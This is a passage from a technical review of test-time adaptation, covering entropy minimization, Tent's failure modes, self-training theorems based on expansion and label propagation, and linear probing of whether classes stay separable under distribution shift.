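Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, analyze this using four Gaussian classes at the corners of a rectangle. The classifier assigns classes by the signs of the two coordinates. They move all four classes by the same vector and model recalibration as mean subtraction. When the classes are equally common, this restores the original performance. They then raise the share of one class from 1/4 to p and lower that of the diagonally opposite class to 1/2 − p. After mean subtraction, the common class is at (3/2 − 2p) times its original distance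 from each boundary. At p = 0.4 it has lost 30% of its margin. Its members are therefore more likely to be mistaken for another class than members of that class are to be mistaken for it, and they are most often mistaken for the nearest class.

Jang and Chung found the same pattern in a ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. They varied the ratio between the largest and smallest class:

| Method | Ratio 1 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 |
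|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 71.7% | 71.3% | 71.4% |
| Recalibration only | 85.2% | 79.0% | 67.0% |
| Tent | 86.3% | 82.9% | 70.4% |

Accuracy without adaptation hardly changes, but recalibration goes from raising accuracy by 13.5 points to lowering it by 4.4. The common classes drop most, and the confusions are mostly between similar classes, such as cats and dogs or automobiles and trucks. These confusions are much the same across corruptions, which suggests that they come from the class imbalance rather than the corruption.

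The two-cluster example also predicts that an entropy step helps after this kind of mistake. However uneven the classes are, d + m(2q − 1) is less than m from the midpoint. The misplaced boundary therefore stays between the two cluster centers, and with tight clusters descent moves it back toward the valley. The results with Tent are partly consistent with this. The entropy step added 1.1 points with equal classes, 3.9 at a ratio of 10 and 3.4 at a ratio of 100, which was not enough to match the unadapted model. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of new natural images, it added almost nothing at any ratio, so the prediction is not reliable.

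### How much of a real shift is a translation

Mean subtraction fully repairs the example because the shift moves every feature by the same amount. In *NEO*, Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025) tested how well mean subtraction works in vision transformers, which are image classifiers with no batch statistics to recalibrate. Their method subtracts the running mean of the target features just before the last layer and changes nothing else. It raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2%.

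The gains varied widely across corruptions. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2% on low-contrast images and from 65.8% to 71.2% on foggy ones, but only from 57.0% to 57.7% on images with Gaussian noise. Noise did shift the mean, however. At severity 5, the average cosine similarity between an image's noisy and clean features was −0.44, and removing the shared displacement raised it to 0.51. Also removing the displacement specific to each class raised it only to 0.64, so much of the remaining difference varied from image to image and can't be corrected by a single offset. Some of the shared displacement may also have been harmless, since it changes a prediction only if it changes some logits more than others.

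The theory behind NEO assumes balanced classes, for the same reason as the calculation above. Yet Murphy and colleagues found that a mean computed from images of one class improved accuracy on the other 999 classes by over 3%. This seems to contradict the two-cluster example, where a mean taken from one class would put the boundary through that class's center.

This is probably because two classes are a special case. In a well-trained classifier, the class means tend to be spread evenly around the origin, so subtracting one class's mean lowers that class's logit and raises all the others about equally. The other 999 classes keep their order and still benefit from removing the shared displacement. The harm falls on the one class used for the estimate, which the reported gain leaves out. Jang and Chung's results fit this explanation, since their losses are concentrated in the common classes.

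### More dimensions, and features that change

In one dimension, the boundary can only slide along the line that joins the two clusters. With more dimensions, it can also rotate, which creates another way to lower entropy. *RDumb* (2023), a study of collapse in test-time adaptation, demonstrates this with two Gaussian classes in a plane and a classifier made of one batch normalization layer and a logistic regression. The shift rotates the data slightly and adds noise, mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes. Tent adapts only the two scale parameters of the normalization layer, which changes how much each coordinate contributes to the prediction.

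With a noise variance of 4 in the main noise direction, Tent found an accurate boundary and stayed there. With a variance of 25, accuracy rose at first, but the boundary kept turning until the classifier was using the noise to make confident predictions, and accuracy collapsed. This happened even though the two classes were equally common and the noise was unrelated to the labels. When the boundary cuts across a direction in which the data are widely spread, many points lie far from it, so their predictions are confident whether or not they are right. The one-dimensional example can't produce this rise and fall, because its only valley is also the most accurate position. An empty region between the right classes therefore isn't enough to keep the boundary accurate if it can lower entropy further by turning elsewhere.

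A shared offset moves all features in the same direction. With many classes, the offset that repairs one boundary can therefore make another less accurate if the shift moved some clusters more than others. The four-class example avoids this problem by giving every class the same displacement.

The example also keeps m, s and k fixed, but in a network all three can change with each gradient step. Raising k lowers entropy by scaling, as described in the previous section. For large k, the slope of J(b) is roughly proportional to 1/k, so the boundary moves more slowly toward the valley as k grows. In *RDumb*, the scale parameters kept growing during long runs, both in the planar example and in a ResNet-50 on corrupted ImageNet photographs, where the growth became visible only well after accuracy had collapsed. Changes in m and s matter more because they can create or remove a valley.

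## What has been proved about clusters and self-training

The two-cluster example assumes Gaussian classes and a single feature. Several theorems give similar results for more realistic data, but most of them are about self-training, in which a model trains on its own predictions for unlabeled data, called pseudo-labels. Tent minimizes entropy, which is closely related to self-training, but how far the theorems apply to Tent depends on how the two methods differ.

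### The cluster assumption

The cluster assumption is that two points in the same cluster probably belong to the same class. Low-density separation is the assumption that the boundary between classes runs through regions with few points. The two are equivalent because clusters are dense regions, and a boundary crosses a cluster exactly when the cluster contains two classes. Chapelle and Zien built classifiers on low-density separation in 2005. Entropy minimization also relies on this assumption, since it moves the boundary toward lower smoothed density.

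This assumption concerns labels as well as inputs. Grandvalet and Bengio's two clouds are good clusters, but they violate it because each contains both classes in equal proportion.

The assumption allows a class to have several clusters. Within the class of dogs, for example, spaniels and greyhounds could form separate clusters, as long as neither contains many cats. The cluster condition in this account is stricter because it requires one cluster per class. If a class has several clusters, correct labels in one may not help correct errors in another.

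Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that earlier proofs based on the cluster assumption used methods that need exponentially more unlabeled examples as the number of dimensions grows. They replaced that assumption with a related condition called expansion. Their theorems apply to deep networks, and the number of examples needed can be much smaller if some network separates the true classes by a wide margin.

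### Neighborhoods, expansion and consistency

Wei and colleagues analyze a two-stage method. A source classifier first gives every target image a pseudo-label. A new classifier then learns to fit these pseudo-labels while keeping its predictions stable under small changes to the image. Their analysis uses four definitions:

- **Neighborhood.** B(x) is the set of points within a small distance r of x or of an altered copy of x, such as a cropped one. Two images are neighbors if their sets overlap, meaning that small changes to each can produce the same image. The neighborhood N(V) of a set V contains all the neighbors of its members, including the members themselves.
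- **Expansion.** A class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every set V that makes up at most a fraction a of the class has a neighborhood at least c times as large, or one that covers the whole class: P(N(V)) ≥ min(c P(V), 1).
- **Consistency.** The consistency loss of a classifier is the share of images x for which some point in B(x) gets a different prediction from x.
- **Separation.** The true labeling has a consistency loss below a small number μ, so few images can change class through a small alteration.

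Expansion requires each class to be connected. If 5% of dog photographs had no neighbors among the other 95%, the neighborhood of that 5% would be just that 5%, so c could not exceed 1. Separation keeps different classes apart. Expansion and separation together are a version of the cluster condition.

Expansion and separation don't require clusters to be compact. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, the classes are Gaussians in d dimensions, each with variance 1/d in every direction. With 2,048 dimensions, two points from the same class are typically about 1.4 apart, but the class centers need to be only about √(log d / d), or 0.06, apart, up to a constant factor. Grouping points by distance would fail here, but expansion and separation both hold. Expansion also holds for curved classes, as long as a sufficiently smooth function generates each one from a Gaussian.

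These definitions describe the distribution of all possible images. Even in a large dataset, the images are so far apart that hardly any are neighbors.

### How neighbors outvote a wrong label

A small set of wrong labels inside a class can't survive if consistency forces it to spread to a larger set of correct ones. For example, let 1,000 photographs stand for all possible photographs of dogs, and suppose that 100 of them have the pseudo-label "cat". Let c = 6, and assume for simplicity that the new classifier is perfectly consistent, so neighbors always get the same prediction. Now suppose it still predicts "cat" for 40 of the 100:

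1. By expansion, the neighborhood of these 40 contains at least 240 dog photographs.
2. By consistency, the classifier must predict "cat" for all 240.
3. At most 100 of the 240 had a wrong pseudo-label, so the classifier contradicts at least 140 correct pseudo-labels.
4. It also contradicts the 60 wrong pseudo-labels that it corrected, making at least 200 disagreements.
5. The true labeling disagrees with only the 100 wrong pseudo-labels. If the classes are well separated, it is also consistent, so it fits the training objective better.

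More generally, if v of the original errors remain, there are at least (6v − 100) + (100 − v) = 5v disagreements. This exceeds 100 when v is more than 20, so at most 20 of the original errors can remain. The classifier can also introduce at most 20 new errors, because with more it would fit the pseudo-labels worse than the true labeling does. So at most 40 photographs are wrong at the end, and the error falls from 10% to at most 4%.

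The full theorem allows some inconsistency:

new error ≤ [2/(c − 1)] × pseudo-label error + [2c/(c − 1)] × μ

With c = 6, a pseudo-label error of 10% and μ = 0.1%, the bound is 4% + 0.24% = 4.24%. The Gaussian example reaches c = 6 for sets of up to 16% of a class if the neighborhood radius is three times larger.

The theorem requires that c is greater than 3 and that, in every class, fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong. A single class with 40% wrong pseudo-labels violates the second condition, even if the average error is 5%. The c used in the bound also can't exceed 1/a, where a is the share of wrong pseudo-labels in the worst class. So if 30% of the pseudo-labels are wrong in every class, the theorem can't guarantee a final error below 25.7%, however strongly the classes expand.

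This is a stricter version of the correct-majority condition, requiring two-thirds rather than half. Each pseudo-label also counts equally here, whereas in entropy minimization an input's influence depends on the confidence of its prediction.

### A partial test of expansion

Wei and colleagues tested expansion on images from the image generator BigGAN so that they could search all the images it can produce instead of a fixed dataset. They trained a classifier on ten broad categories such as dogs, birds and cars, and it misclassified 6.26% of new images. They then took 200 images per category and searched for a similar image that the classifier got wrong. They found one within a small fixed distance for 20% of the images.

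The set of errors therefore had a neighborhood about 3.2 times its own size, just above the required 3. The search was approximate, so the true ratio could be higher. But the test covered only one set, and expansion has to hold for every small set within each class. It also involved no distribution shift.

Self-training with a consistency penalty then raised accuracy from 93.74% to 95.69%. The new classifier was right on 67% of the misclassified images that the search had found (leaving out those almost identical to their starting image). It corrected more of those close to their starting image, as the outvoting argument predicts.

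### What changes when the labels are not fixed

The outvoting argument holds only if the pseudo-labels stay fixed. In step 5, the 140 correct pseudo-labels count against the new classifier because it can't change them. Entropy minimization instead reinforces whatever the model currently predicts, so once a correct prediction flips, further training reinforces the error.

Wei and colleagues compared the two approaches on six shifts between datasets of digits, traffic signs and small photographs. The table shows accuracy on the target data. All the adapted models were trained with a consistency penalty. The entropy-only models also trained on labeled source data. In the last column, the entropy loss replaced the pseudo-labels that the model fitted worst.

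| Source → target | Source only | Entropy, no pseudo-labels | Pseudo-labels | Pseudo-labels and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → SVHN | 35.8% | 20.6% | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 57.3% | 28.9% | 81.4% | 93.8% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 85.4% | 83.2% | 97.9% | 98.9% |
| SynDigits → SVHN | 86.3% | 83.6% | 93.8% | 94.8% |
| SynSigns → GTSRB | 77.8% | 42.8% | 93.0% | 95.4% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 58.7% | 67.6% | 63.9% | 67.0% |

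Without pseudo-labels, entropy minimization did worse than no adaptation on five of the six shifts. Adding it to pseudo-labels helped on all six. Most results are from single runs, but several of the differences are very large.

Tent improved accuracy when adapting from SVHN to MNIST, so the entropy loss doesn't always fail on that shift. Tent starts from a trained model and changes less than 1% of its parameters, which may keep predictions close to the original ones and so partly substitute for fixed pseudo-labels. The theorem doesn't cover this. It also describes only the best solution to a training objective and doesn't show that gradient descent finds it.

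### Spreading labels from source groups to target groups

The theorem above requires pseudo-labels to be mostly correct on the target already. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by letting correct labels spread from the source data. In subpopulation shift, the classes stay the same but the mix of groups within each class changes. For example, half of the source vehicles might be cars and half motorcycles, while 90% of the target vehicles are motorcycles. The target can also contain groups the source lacks, such as new dog breeds.

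Their setup pairs each source group Sᵢ with a target group Tᵢ of the same class. There can be many more groups than classes. The union of each pair must satisfy expansion, so the two groups have to be close enough for neighbors to link them. The method then works as follows:

1. A "teacher" classifier labels the source data. In every source group, it must predict the correct class more often than any other class, by a margin g.
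2. A new classifier learns to agree with the teacher on the source data only.
3. The new classifier must also have a consistency loss of at most μ on the source and target data combined.

The third step spreads labels across each pair. If the new classifier labels the source dogs correctly and can't change its prediction between neighbors, it has to label the linked target dogs correctly too. With expansion for sets of up to half of each pair, the bound is

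target error ≤ max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × 8vμ/g

where v is the largest factor by which any group's share grows between source and target. Suppose c = 2, the teacher is right on 80% of each source group in a two-class problem (so g = 0.6), and motorcycles grow from 50% to 90% of a class whose overall share stays fixed (so v = 1.8). With μ = 0.1%, the target error is at most 7.2%. With μ = 0.01%, it is at most 0.72%.

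The bound doesn't depend on the teacher's accuracy on the target, so it holds even if the teacher is wrong on every target image. The theorem also allows some small groups to be entirely mislabeled, as long as their total share stays within the bound. Wei and colleagues' theorem is stricter because it treats each class as one connected whole.

In the two-cluster example, after a shift of 1.5, the lower target cluster is still closer to the lower source cluster than to the upper one. After a shift of 2.5, it is closer to the upper one, so it is more likely to get the wrong label from its neighbors. Label propagation would therefore probably fail in the same case as entropy minimization. Cai and colleagues extend their theorem to include a third, unlabeled dataset that links source and target, an idea related to adapting through gradual shifts.

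A partial test applied FixMatch, an existing method that trains a network to predict consistently on altered copies of an image, to a subpopulation shift between image datasets. FixMatch did over 8% better than methods that match the overall source and target distributions.

This result is harder to apply to test-time adaptation than the previous one, because Tent has no source images from which correct labels could spread. Its only source information is in the model's parameters, so its starting predictions matter more than they do in this theorem.

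### When entropy minimization drops an unreliable feature

Chen and colleagues proved a theorem about a procedure much closer to entropy minimization. Their classifier is linear and has two kinds of input. The first, x₁, is reliable, like the shape of a digit. The second, x₂, is unreliable because it predicts the label in the source data but is unrelated to it in the target data, like the digit's color in the experiment described earlier.

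In the simplest version, the true class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. On the target data, x₁ is Gaussian with mean ym, and x₂ is zero-mean Gaussian noise for both classes. The logit is z = w₁x₁ + w₂·x₂. Source training has given w₂ a nonzero value, which adaptation should bring to zero.

Two simplifications make the proof possible. The first is to rescale the weights to a fixed length R after each gradient step, so the model can't lower entropy just by increasing all its logits. The second is to replace entropy with exp(−|z|), which has a similar shape but is steepest at the decision boundary, where entropy is flat. The paper reports the same effect in experiments with the true entropy.

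With this loss, entropy minimization is exactly equivalent to self-training that recomputes its pseudo-labels after every gradient step. Each pseudo-label y is the sign of z, so the usual training loss exp(−yz) has the same value and slope as exp(−|z|). Alternating between assigning labels and updating the model resembles Expectation-Maximization, a standard method for fitting clusters.

Nothing in the loss directly penalizes the unreliable feature, so it isn't obvious why w₂ should shrink. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that x₂ adds noise to every logit, and the effect of noise on the loss depends on how far the logit is from the boundary. Suppose that the noise is either +2 or −2:

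| Logit from x₁ alone | Loss without noise | Average loss with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

For an input at 3, noise raises the loss, so gradient descent reduces the weight on x₂. For an input at 0, noise moves the prediction away from the boundary and lowers the loss, so gradient descent increases that weight. The weight on the unreliable feature x₂ goes to zero only if inputs like the one at 3 have more influence than inputs like the one at 0.

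This is why the theorem places a condition on the starting classifier. If its target error is below a threshold, w₂ shrinks below any chosen size ε in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε), and the classifier converges to the most accurate one available. If all the features have the same standard deviation s and t = Rs is at most 3.19, the threshold is

Φ(−t − √(2 log(3.19/t)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is highest at t ≈ 0.53, where it is about 0.8%. Larger values of t or unequal spreads only lower it. The Gaussian theorem therefore applies only if the starting classifier is already more than 99% accurate on the target data.

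In practice, entropy minimization can succeed when the initial classifier is much less accurate than the theorem requires. Chen and colleagues used photographs of faces and made hair color perfectly correlated with gender in the source data but not in the target data. A network trained on the source photographs to predict gender was 81% accurate on the target. Entropy minimization, combined with continued training on source labels, raised this to 88%, and most of the corrected mistakes had come from relying on hair color. The theorem's threshold is therefore sufficient but far from necessary, although their digit classifier that started at 72% accuracy got worse.

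A second theorem replaces the Gaussian signal with a mixture of smooth, single-peaked distributions that are well separated. It guarantees that the classifier stops using the unreliable feature but doesn't bound the final error. At the start, the classifier must give enough weight to x₁, its average loss must be low, and x₂ must contribute little variance to the logit (at most 0.03 with the suggested constant). The rotating boundary in *RDumb* likewise stayed accurate only when the noise was weak enough.

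A low average loss doesn't guarantee that self-training will reduce the weight on the unreliable feature. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which the model classifies most inputs correctly with extreme confidence, but a few have logits near zero. The confident inputs have almost no gradient, so the few near zero determine most of the update and increase the weight on the unreliable feature. The same problem occurred in the ten-photograph example when nine correct predictions were at +8. To rule this out, the theorem requires the logits to be spread continuously between uncertain and confident.

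A further experiment tested whether the theorem describes the mechanism in a neural network. It divided handwritten digits into two classes (0–4 and 5–9) and compared the network's logits for the same digit in different colors, before and after adaptation. For 9,251 of 10,000 test digits, the average logit kept its sign and moved away from zero, while the variation caused by color shrank. Adaptation corrected 349 predictions, 271 of which fitted this pattern, and made 86 correct predictions wrong.

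In these corrections, the reliable feature already favored the right class, but color had outweighed it. The correction came mainly from reducing the weight on color, which rotated the boundary rather than sliding it into a gap.

### Many labelings have the same entropy

None of these results shows that minimizing entropy can find the correct labels without a good starting point. With two classes, the obstacle is that the logits z and −z have the same entropy, a symmetry in Shamsi and colleagues' lemma. If a model could flip the sign of each logit separately, 20 inputs would have 2²⁰ (about a million) labelings with exactly the same total entropy, and only one would be correct.

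A real model can't do this because it uses the same parameters for every input. Clusters restrict it further, because a boundary through a dense cluster leaves the model uncertain about many inputs, which raises entropy. But a model can still give an entire cluster the wrong label. With ten clusters and ten classes, there are 10¹⁰ ways to give each cluster a single label. In 3,628,800 of these, every class gets exactly one cluster, so requiring the model to use all classes equally still leaves millions of possibilities.

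In Chen and colleagues' linear model, reversing all the weights changes every z to −z, which flips every prediction but leaves the loss unchanged. The most accurate classifier and its opposite therefore minimize the loss equally well. The gradient also reverses, so training that starts from the opposite of a classifier that meets the theorem's condition ends at the opposite of the best classifier. For example, if the theorem guarantees success from a classifier with 0.5% error, training from its opposite, which has 99.5% error, is guaranteed to fail.

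Wei and colleagues reach the same limit in a theorem that uses no labels. Assuming separation and expansion with c greater than 1 for sets of up to half a class, they show that the most consistent classifier has an error of at most max(c/(c − 1), 2) × μ, or 3μ when c = 1.5. They measure this error after matching the predicted classes to the true ones in the best possible way. The clusters show which images belong together, but the class names have to come from the starting classifier. The theorem also requires the classifier to predict every class often enough, which Tent does not, because a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent.

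Which low-entropy solution a model reaches can also depend on chance. Shamsi and colleagues' five runs started from the same model and ended with nearly equal entropy but very different accuracy. The adapted parameters were an average of 0.92 from their starting values and 0.51 from those of the other runs, so the runs reached substantially different solutions. To reduce the effect of chance, Shamsi and colleagues adapt several copies of the model and average the predictions. For a vision transformer adapted on one image at a time, this raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 from 60.6% to 62.2%, and to 63.4% when they also pushed the copies to disagree. Averaging can't help if most of the copies make the same mistake.

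### Which assumptions can be checked

Starting accuracy is the easiest assumption to check if some target labels are available. With 100 labeled images per class, an estimate of 30% wrong pseudo-labels has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a class's error rate from the one-third limit only if the two are far apart. Benchmarks include target labels, but they are often unavailable when a model is in use. The teacher's margin in Cai and colleagues' theorem is easier to estimate because it needs only source labels.

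We can test a model's consistency without labels by searching for small changes to an input that alter the model's prediction. Each such change proves an inconsistency, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Testing whether the true classes are separated is harder because it requires the correct label of every altered image. Assuming that they are separated is reasonable for tiny changes to clear photographs, but much less reasonable for severe corruptions that hide the object.

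Expansion can't be verified from a finite dataset, because it concerns every small set of possible images. The BigGAN test could cover only one such set, and it required a generator. A larger neighborhood radius makes expansion easier to satisfy but weakens separation, because images of different classes are more likely to be neighbors. Checking whether Chen and colleagues' theorem applies requires knowing which features are unreliable. They could test this because they had controlled the colors, but a network's features usually aren't already divided into reliable and unreliable ones.

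Linear separability is easier to measure. A linear probe, a new linear head trained with labels on frozen features, shows whether flat boundaries can still separate the classes after a shift. The theorems require more than this, because a probe can succeed even if no low-density gap separates the classes or if the original head mislabels whole clusters. But if a probe trained on enough labeled data fails, changing only a linear head cannot recover the classes from those features.

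## Whether classes stay linearly separable after a shift

A shift can lower accuracy by destroying class information in the features, or by preserving that information but moving features to the wrong side of the head's boundaries. Entropy minimization is more likely to correct errors in the second case. A linear probe can distinguish the two cases if some target labels are available.

### How the probe works

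The test has four steps:

1. Freeze every layer that produces the features, and compute the features of a set of labeled target images.
2. Divide these images into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a new linear head on the training part, usually by logistic regression.
4. Compare the accuracy of the new head and the original head on the held-out part.

Suppose the original head is 50% accurate on held-out noisy photographs and the new head is 80% accurate. Both use the same features, so the 30-point gap comes from where the original head puts its boundaries. If retraining the whole network with target labels raises accuracy to 85%, information lost from the features probably accounts for another five points.

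The probe's score is a lower bound on how linearly separable the classes are, because too few labels or poor training can also reduce it. The score applies only to the features as they are when probed, so a probe of Tent's starting point should use the recalibrated features. Tent then keeps changing the features, so a low score limits Tent less than it limits methods that change only the head.

### Why the held-out part matters

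For two classes, a linear head on ResNet-50's 2,048 features has 2,049 parameters, including the bias. Choosing them to produce any given logits on 2,049 photographs means solving 2,049 linear equations in as many unknowns, a system that normally has a solution. The head can therefore separate that many photographs perfectly even if their labels are random, so its accuracy on them doesn't show whether the features contain class information.

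For example, two equally common classes might have Gaussian features in 2,048 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction. The new head points from one class's average training feature to the other's. If the true centers are 4 apart, the best possible head is 97.7% accurate.

| Labeled images | Distance between centers | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
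| 100 | 0 | >99.9% | 50% |
| 100 | 4 | >99.9% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 99.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 98% | 97% |

In the first row, the classes have identical distributions, yet the head classifies almost every training image correctly. Scoring the head on held-out images reveals that its training accuracy overstates separability. A held-out score can also understate separability. In the second row, it is well below what the features allow because 100 labels are too few to find the right direction in 2,048 dimensions.

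*Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) studies the role of dimension by keeping only the d directions in which the features vary most, training a probe on partly wrong labels, and scoring it on correctly labeled test images for different values of d.

The corruption benchmarks contain many versions of each photograph. If a random split puts a foggy version in the training set and a blurred version of the same photograph in the held-out set, the probe may do well by matching the photograph instead of the class. All versions of a photograph should therefore go in the same set.

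### Retraining the head for a new image style

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked whether networks fail on new distributions because they learn the wrong features or because the last layer combines good features badly. They used four image collections: Office-Home, PACS, VLCS and DomainNet. Within each collection, the same classes appear in several domains, which in PACS include photographs, paintings and sketches.

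For each test domain, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the other domains and then froze its features. They trained a new linear head on labeled images from all the domains, including the test domain, and tested it on different images from that domain. They called this "cheating" because the usual benchmark rules don't allow any training on the test domain. As an upper reference, they also trained the whole network on all the domains.

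The new head beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually came close to the fully retrained network and sometimes did better. On a few domains it was about 5 points behind, probably because the frozen features had lost something that full training could recover. The new head also had to work on every domain at once, which may have lowered its accuracy on the test domain.

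Rosenfeld and colleagues tested whether the high score came simply from having many features by training the same kind of head on features from the network before fine-tuning. This didn't reliably give good accuracy, so fine-tuning on the other domains must have contributed useful features. They also reduced the number of features, which usually lowered accuracy. The advantage over ordinary training shrank when very few features were left, but the overall pattern remained.

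This is strong evidence that much of the loss under a change of image style can come from the head, but it doesn't show that a model could find the better head without labels.

### Retraining the head when a misleading cue stops working

Some shifts change how often a misleading cue agrees with the class. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a network can get high average accuracy by using the background. The smallest of the four combinations of bird and background has 56 training images, and the largest has 3,498.

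In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks normally on such data, then replaced the head with one trained on a small labeled set in which all groups were equally common. Because there were few labels for so many features, they added a penalty that pushes the weights of irrelevant features to zero. The table shows accuracy on the worst-classified group.

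| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell on all four datasets, including from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds. This is expected, because the misleading cue is useful when most images resemble the training data.

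Another test shows how much information about the birds the original features already contained. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird matched its background. Its worst-group accuracy on mixed backgrounds was only 38.4%. When they put the birds on a plain gray background, the same network, with its original head, reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on gray backgrounds. Pretraining on ImageNet may have helped, though they report similar results on other datasets without it.

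They also found a limit, using artificial images whose top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and whose bottom half showed the object that determined the class. When the digit matched the class in every training image, the network relied on the digit, and its worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new head could still recover the class with high accuracy if the object was another digit or an item of clothing, but it did much worse if the object was a small photograph of a car or truck, which is harder to learn. When the digit matched the class in 99% of training images, recovery worked well for all three kinds of object.

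On ImageNet-C, Kirichenko and colleagues' new head raised accuracy only from 39.8% to 40.7%, far less than recalibration did. They trained the head on clean photographs and versions with altered textures, not on corrupted ones, so the small gain doesn't mean that corruption makes the classes inseparable.

### Corrupted images and current pretrained models

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou et al., 2026) gives more direct evidence on corruption. The study probed 15 pretrained vision transformers on 18 datasets, including three corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. The table shows probe accuracy on the final features of four models, each with 307 million parameters. ViT was trained on labeled images, and the others mostly without class labels.

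| Model | Clean | Low contrast | Motion blur | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 94.9% | 90.2% | 79.5% | 74.5% |
| DINOv2 | 99.0% | 96.1% | 87.4% | 85.3% |
| DINOv3 | 98.8% | 95.6% | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| AIMv2 | 98.1% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 76.2% |

The probe is far more accurate than guessing, which would be right about 10% of the time with ten classes, so the classes remain largely separable. But they are clearly less separable than before. For DINOv3, the probe's error rises from 1.2% on clean images to 11.6% on images with speckle noise. In all four models, low contrast reduces separability much less than blur or noise does. Some of the added error may come from the images themselves, if the noise hides the object.

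These scores don't show how much accuracy a better head would recover, because that also requires the original head's accuracy on the same features. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) makes this comparison for artificial textures generated from photographs of real ones. Probes trained on the artificial textures could classify them, and did better as the textures became more complex. Probes trained on the real textures failed to generalize to the artificial ones. So the features contained some class information that a head trained on the real textures couldn't use.

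The final features may also lack information that earlier parts of the network still have. Odonnat and colleagues probed the outputs of eight components in each layer and took the best. On speckle noise, this raised accuracy over the final features by 4.4 points for AIMv2 but only 0.5 points for DINOv3. These gains are somewhat optimistic because they chose the best output using test accuracy.

They then trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on five corruptions at severities 1, 3 and 5. Averaged over the 15 models, the advantage of the best location grew with severity, and the best layer moved earlier in the network. This suggests later layers make the features less stable under strong corruption. A new head on the final features can't undo this, but Tent also adapts earlier layers, so it might recover some of the information. If so, a probe on the final features before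 adaptation would underestimate what Tent could achieve.

### When the features are at fault

Two lines of work challenge the view that ordinary training already produces good enough features. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) started from pretrained models such as CLIP, whose features hold up unusually well under distribution shift. For each pretrained model, or teacher, they trained a new network with the same architecture to reproduce its features on source images. They then trained linear heads on both networks' features using the source labels, and tested both on shifted data. The experiment covered six teachers and eight benchmarks.

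The students did about as well as their teachers on source data but much worse on shifted data. Robustness here means accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's source accuracy would predict. On the five ImageNet-based benchmarks, the students closed only about half the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the teachers, and they closed even less of it on a wildlife-camera dataset and DomainNet. Two networks can therefore have similar features on source data but different features on shifted data.

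Zhang and colleagues propose an explanation that doesn't require a misleading cue. They prove that a two-layer network of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, can learn background features uncorrelated with the class. A unit that responds mainly to dogs learns mainly from dog photographs. If those photographs have some average background, training adds it to the unit's weights along with the features of the dog. In a linear network, the background contributions from dog and cat photographs cancel out, so the network doesn't learn the background.

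A small example shows how this could remove class information. Suppose one unit receives +1 from the animal in a dog photograph and −1 in a cat photograph, plus 1.5 from the background in both:

- Before the shift, its inputs are 2.5 for dogs and 0.5 for cats, so its output distinguishes them.
- If the shift reverses the background to −1.5, its inputs are −0.5 and −2.5, so its output is zero for both.

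A matching unit that responds mainly to cats would also output zero for both animals, so no head could separate the classes using these two units. If the background contributed only 0.5, the dog unit would still output 0.5 for dogs and zero for cats after the shift, so a new head could separate them.

The results show that a head trained on the source can fail even when the features fit the source well. However, neither the experiment nor the theorem tests separability with target labels, so we don't know how much a head trained on the target would recover. The students might have kept the class information in a form that needed a different head.

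Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) raise the other challenge in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They analyze a small network trained on data with two useful features: a stable one, whose relationship to the class is the same in every dataset, and a spurious one, whose relationship to the class changes between datasets. In their main example, the stable feature agrees with the label in 75% of images, while the spurious one agrees in 90% in one training set and 80% in the other. They prove that ordinary training learns both features but strengthens the spurious one more at every step.

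This partly supports the results on retraining the head, because the network does learn the stable feature. A linear head can compensate for a weak feature by giving it a large weight, but that also amplifies any noise in the feature, and the right direction is harder to find with few labels. The failure Kirichenko and colleagues reported with cars and trucks fits this account, since the digit was much easier to learn and predicted the class perfectly.

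Chen, Huang and colleagues also found that later training designed to favor stable features rarely learned new ones. Its success depended heavily on how well ordinary training had already learned the stable feature. They therefore repeatedly trained the network on examples it still misclassified, while preserving what it had learned from the others. This improved results on colored digits and on six datasets with real-world shifts. The improvement suggests that the original features were not as good as possible, but these methods didn't use target labels, so the new features may only have made an existing boundary easier to find.

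Whether classes stay linearly separable seems to depend on the shift. Retraining the head recovers most of the lost accuracy under many style changes and several misleading cues. It works less well when the network hardly learned the relevant feature. Blur and noise reduce separability even in current models.

### Separable, clustered and reachable

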